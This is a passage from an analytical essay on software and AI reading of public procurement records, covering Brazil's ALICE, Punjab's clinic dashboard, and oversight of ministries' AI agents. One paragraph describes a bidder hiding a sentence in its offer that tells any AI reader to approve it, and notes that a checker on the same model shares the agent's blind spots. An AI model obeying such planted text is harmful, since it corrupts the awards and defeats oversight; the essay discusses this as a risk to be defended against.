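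The minister cannot alter the bidders' own files. If the ministry claims that its agent scored every bid it received in March, a firm with a signed receipt for a March bid that is missing from the agent's log can show that either the claim or the log is wrong. The firm cannot show from its own file whether the agent treated its rivals more generously, because only the ministry has all the bids.

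## Can software do the reading?

Many of the records described so far had few readers, often because reading them took too much work. In Ukraine, for example, buyers signed 257,000 direct awards above the legal threshold in 14 months. An auditor who spent half an hour on each would need about 128,500 hours, or roughly 70 years of full-time work. A language model can read the same contracts in days. An advocate of tamper-proof records can therefore argue that governments should seal records now because software will soon read them all.

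The registrar's expected penalty partly supports this argument. In the old registry it was 120, partly because the chance that anyone read the title was 0.02. If software reads every title, that chance rises to 1 and the expected penalty to 6,000, which is more than the developer's bribe of 5,000. But this assumes that prosecutors still act on a tenth of cases when they receive fifty times as many. If they can only handle as many cases as before, the chance of action falls to 0.002 and the expected penalty is 120 again. The registrar refuses the bribe only if prosecutors act on more than one case in twelve.

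### From red flags to language models

The simplest screening software applies fixed rules, called red flags, to every purchase. For the school roof, the rules might look like this:

| Red flag | What the software checks | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Single bidder | Number of offers | The district has only one roofer |
| Short deadline | Days between the notice and the closing date | A storm tore off the old roof |
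| Barred supplier | The winner's tax number against a list of banned firms | The ban has just expired |
| High price | Price per tile against earlier purchases | The school is on an island |
| Restrictive wording | Phrases that often exclude rivals | A safety rule requires the certificate |

One of the longest-running systems of this kind is ALICE, which Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), the federal executive's internal auditor, developed in 2014. Borges, Belga and colleagues report in *ALICE* that the system collects about 500 tenders a day from government portals and runs more than 40 tests on each. It searches the documents for suspicious phrases, checks firms against 46 government databases, and compares prices with past purchases, allowing for quantity and location.

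A phrase search misses an unfair requirement when the buyer words it in a new way, but a language model may still recognise it. Brazil's audit courts have a newer tool, Alice 360, that uses language models to extract item descriptions from PDF files, with about 98% accuracy in internal tests. Extracting a description is easier than judging whether a requirement is fair, so this result is weak evidence that language models can judge fairness.

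### What auditors did with ALICE's alerts

When ALICE flags a tender, CGU auditors decide whether to pursue it. A typical check takes two auditors eight days, according to Souto (2024), a student thesis on the system. They choose the risky tenders on the first day, study them until the fifth, meet the buyer on the sixth and send a preliminary report on the seventh, a day before bidding. A conventional CGU audit takes more than 400 days on average, so a school buying a roof, for example, would have paid for it before the audit ended.

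In 2023 ALICE analysed 190,923 purchases and its alerts led to 203 audits, according to OECD's *Robot Alice*. That is one audit for every 940 purchases, though the auditors evidently chose large ones, since they covered 27 billion reais of spending. Between 2019 and 2022 the alerts led to the suspension or cancellation of bids worth 9.7 billion reais, roughly $2 billion. The CGU counts only 1.3 billion reais in financial benefits for the same years. This gap is unsurprising because a suspended tender can return in a corrected form.

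None of these figures includes the number of alerts, so they can't show what share of alerts was correct. The closest available figure comes from 38 tenders that CGU auditors examined with ALICE's help between December 2018 and November 2019. They found problems in 33 (87%). Buyers revoked eight tenders, suspended 14 and adjusted ten. The auditors probably concentrated on the most suspicious tenders, so the share of all alerts that were correct is likely to be lower.

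The federal audit court (TCU) assists Congress and is independent of the ministries it audits. It received ALICE's source code from the CGU in 2016 and developed its own version. Between April 2022 and February 2023, the TCU used its version to examine 95 technology tenders worth over 6 billion reais, and sent 42 emails in the process.

Menezes (2022) traced what happened after individual alerts at the court. In 2017 an army school planned to spend 473,760 reais on catering for 14 events, including shrimp pastries and a Japanese food station. After the court contacted the school, it cancelled the tender, two days after approving the result. In 2018 an air force unit estimated that hiring sound trucks, tents and portable toilets would cost 4.65 million reais. After an alert, it withdrew the tender and issued a new one with an estimate of 1.02 million. The estimated price of hiring a toilet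 fell from 1,447 reais to 300.

Menezes then searched the court's website for the names of the officials responsible in a dozen cases from 2017 to 2019, and found no sign that any had been penalized. Some may have been disciplined by their own agencies, and some of the high estimates were probably honest mistakes. But the court closed the army school's case because the cancellation had left nothing to decide. As in DoZorro's cases in Ukraine, a bad purchase was avoided with little consequence for the officials.

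At the CGU, the software also needed a human reader. Souto reports that use of ALICE declined in 2018, although the technology was adequate, because no procedure required audit teams to follow up its alerts. Use recovered after the CGU redesigned the process and connected ALICE to its audit management system, which now automatically creates tasks for the most serious alerts.

### False alarms and scarce auditors

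Better software can find more suspicious purchases than auditors can investigate. Suppose a country makes 200,000 purchases a year and 1% of them are corrupt. The software flags 90% of the corrupt purchases and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones:

- corrupt purchases flagged: 2,000 × 0.9 = 1,800
- honest purchases flagged: 198,000 × 0.05 = 9,900

Only 15% of the 11,700 alerts are correct, and a body that can carry out 203 audits a year will investigate fewer than 2% of all the alerts. If a language model reads the flagged files and removes nine tenths of the false alarms, 65% of the remaining 2,790 alerts are correct. The auditors then waste far less time, but they can still investigate only about 7% of those alerts.

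AI agents might help with the investigations too. *Building a Future Digital Audit Workforce* (Willig and Schreyer, 2026), by two members of the Swiss Federal Audit Office, describes an auditor asking an agent to find suspicious accounting entries. The agent runs approved tools in turn to extract the entries, pick out anomalies and rank them by risk. In an illustration with invented numbers, it narrows 15,420 entries to 127 anomalies and then to 23 high-risk cases for the auditor. The article mentions "early experiments" at the office but gives no results. *Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce* (2026), a later article by the same pair, cites an estimate by the four largest accounting firms that agents will do 20 to 30% of a typical financial audit by 2029.

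Most public auditors do not yet rely on software to read records. Heyaca and Pallotta consulted 15 institutions for *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* and found a gap between pilot projects and tools in regular use. One obstacle is that governments keep their data in fragmented systems, and this fragmentation is likely to be worse in states with weak oversight.

### Red rows on a dashboard in Punjab

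The best evidence from a place with weak institutions comes from a test of a much simpler flag. In Punjab, a Pakistani province of 100 million people, surprise visitors in 2011 found doctors at only 24% of rural clinics during opening hours. The health department then gave inspectors in 18 of 35 districts, chosen by lottery, a smartphone app that sent their reports to an online dashboard for senior officials. The app recorded the time and place of each inspection and required a photo of the inspector with all the staff marked present.

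After six months, inspectors in the districts with the app had visited 52% of clinics in the previous month, against 26% elsewhere. After a year the gap had shrunk to 10 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. *Data and Policy Decisions* (Callen and colleagues, 2020) found no clear improvement in staff attendance overall.

The researchers also built a second test into the dashboard. If an inspector found three or more of a clinic's seven staff absent, the report appeared in red. Nobody outside the research team knew the rule. Officials could open reports with two absences, but the dashboard did not highlight them. The researchers compared clinics just above and below the threshold. On surprise visits 11 to 25 days later, doctors were present at about 41% of the flagged clinics and 24% of the others. Officials said they looked at the dashboard about once a week, and the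 most likely explanation for the difference is that they reprimanded doctors at the flagged clinics.

This supports the objection, because colouring a row cost almost nothing and apparently made powerful people act. The whole system cost $17,800 to set up and $510 a month to run. But the estimate is based on only 130 reports, and when the comparison includes clinics further from the line, it shrinks to about 8 points and is no longer statistically significant.

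The effect also depended on local politics. Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Public Sector Absence*, found that a flag raised doctors' attendance by 36 points in the third of constituencies with the most competitive elections and had no detectable effect in the least competitive third. In the competitive constituencies, attendance rose only among doctors who did not know their local politician personally, though this finding rests on just 91 reports.

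Officials explained why in interviews. Forty percent said that somebody influential had pressed them or a colleague to spare an underperforming employee or give someone a preferred post. Inspectors in the least competitive constituencies reported an average of about six instances of such pressure from provincial politicians, compared with 1.4 in the most competitive. Politicians have reasons to protect clinic staff, who help draw up voter lists and oversee polling stations. The researchers suggest publishing the dashboard so that voters can see which clinics have no doctor, but politicians objected to this during the experiment.

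Better software would probably have made little difference in the safe constituencies, because officials there received the same red rows as their colleagues elsewhere and the absent doctors had protectors.

### Access, skill, motive, power and safety

Someone placed to read a record needs five things, and skill is the one software supplies most directly. Software can spot a price that is out of line with 10,000 others, and it checks the last file as thoroughly as the first. A villager who could never have interpreted a tender might now ask a chatbot whether the requirements look normal.

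Software can make up for weak motives to a limited extent. Someone who would not spend a week on a suspicious contract may spend five minutes on it. But the auditors who did not follow up ALICE's alerts in 2018 already had the analysis. Cloudflare also had software monitoring the certificate logs, but the company missed the false certificates for its own address partly because the alerts were too noisy.

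An outsider's software can't read a record that its holder won't release, such as the log of a ministry's agent. In Punjab and Brazil, power also came from official position, not from the software. Officials in Punjab could reprimand doctors because of their rank, and Brazilian buyers responded to the TCU because it is an audit court.

Software can't be intimidated, but a person still has to sign the complaint it drafts. Better analysis would not have protected the entrepreneur who was allegedly kidnapped over AKSHI's tenders. Software may make reading safer in one way, because someone abroad can now use it to examine a country's contracts without local expertise.

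### Who runs the screening tool

A ministry that deploys an AI agent could buy a second AI to check the agent's log and call this oversight, but the second AI would add little if the ministry chose its instructions, set its thresholds and decided who received its alerts. The CGU has reduced ALICE's false alarms by switching off tests that perform poorly. In a state with weak oversight, an official with the same authority could switch off a test that kept flagging the minister's cousin. An outsider would need a history of the tests as well as the purchases to notice the change.

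Early alerts can also help corrupt buyers avoid detection. More than 900 people in 312 public bodies receive ALICE's reports, and at the end of 2024 about a quarter of the recipients worked for bodies that the CGU audits. The CGU also plans to show alerts to buyers while they are still drafting a tender. This would let honest buyers fix mistakes before anyone bids, but corrupt ones could reword the requirements until the alert disappears.

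The checker may also share the weaknesses of the agent it checks. Suppose the agent that scores bids overlooks a forged certificate 10% of the time, and so does the checker. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook it in 1% of cases. If both run on the same language model and fail on the same forgeries, both overlook it in 10% of cases. A bidder could exploit this by hiding a sentence in its offer that instructs any AI reading the file to approve it. Using a different company's model would reduce the overlap but not remove it, since models often learn from similar text. Models also have trouble detecting subtle changes to a log, as the tests on altered agent records showed.

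Willig and Schreyer recommend comprehensive logging and independent review for the auditor's own agents. That is sensible, but an audit office then has to find a reader for its agent's log too. Brazil has a partial answer. The CGU and the TCU answer to different branches of government and run separate versions of ALICE on many of the same tenders, so a minister who wanted to suppress an alert would have to influence both.

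### Readers who need no permission

Advocates can reply that where records are public, people outside government can run the software. A journalist can run it on every contract a ministry has signed, and a foreign lender can check all the purchases made with its loan. A roofing firm can screen thousands of tenders for requirements that unfairly exclude it, including tenders it would never have found by hand. None of them needs a ministry's approval, and officials cannot switch off their tests.

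The strongest argument for using software to read records is that it can help lenders, losing bidders and journalists, who have some of the power to act that software lacks. A lender can stop payments, and a losing bidder in Ukraine can get a ruling from the Antimonopoly Committee. If software makes complaints much easier to write, the committee may need more staff or its own screening tool to keep up. Journalists have less formal power, but a newspaper that can check a whole country's purchases may find one that forces a deputy minister to resign.

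The reply works much better for procurement portals than for AI agents, whose logs ministries normally keep private. Even the EU's AI Act does not give rival firms or reporters access to them. A government could publish the agent's log for each tender after signing the contract, with trade secrets removed. Outsiders could then use software to compare how the agent treated each bidder.
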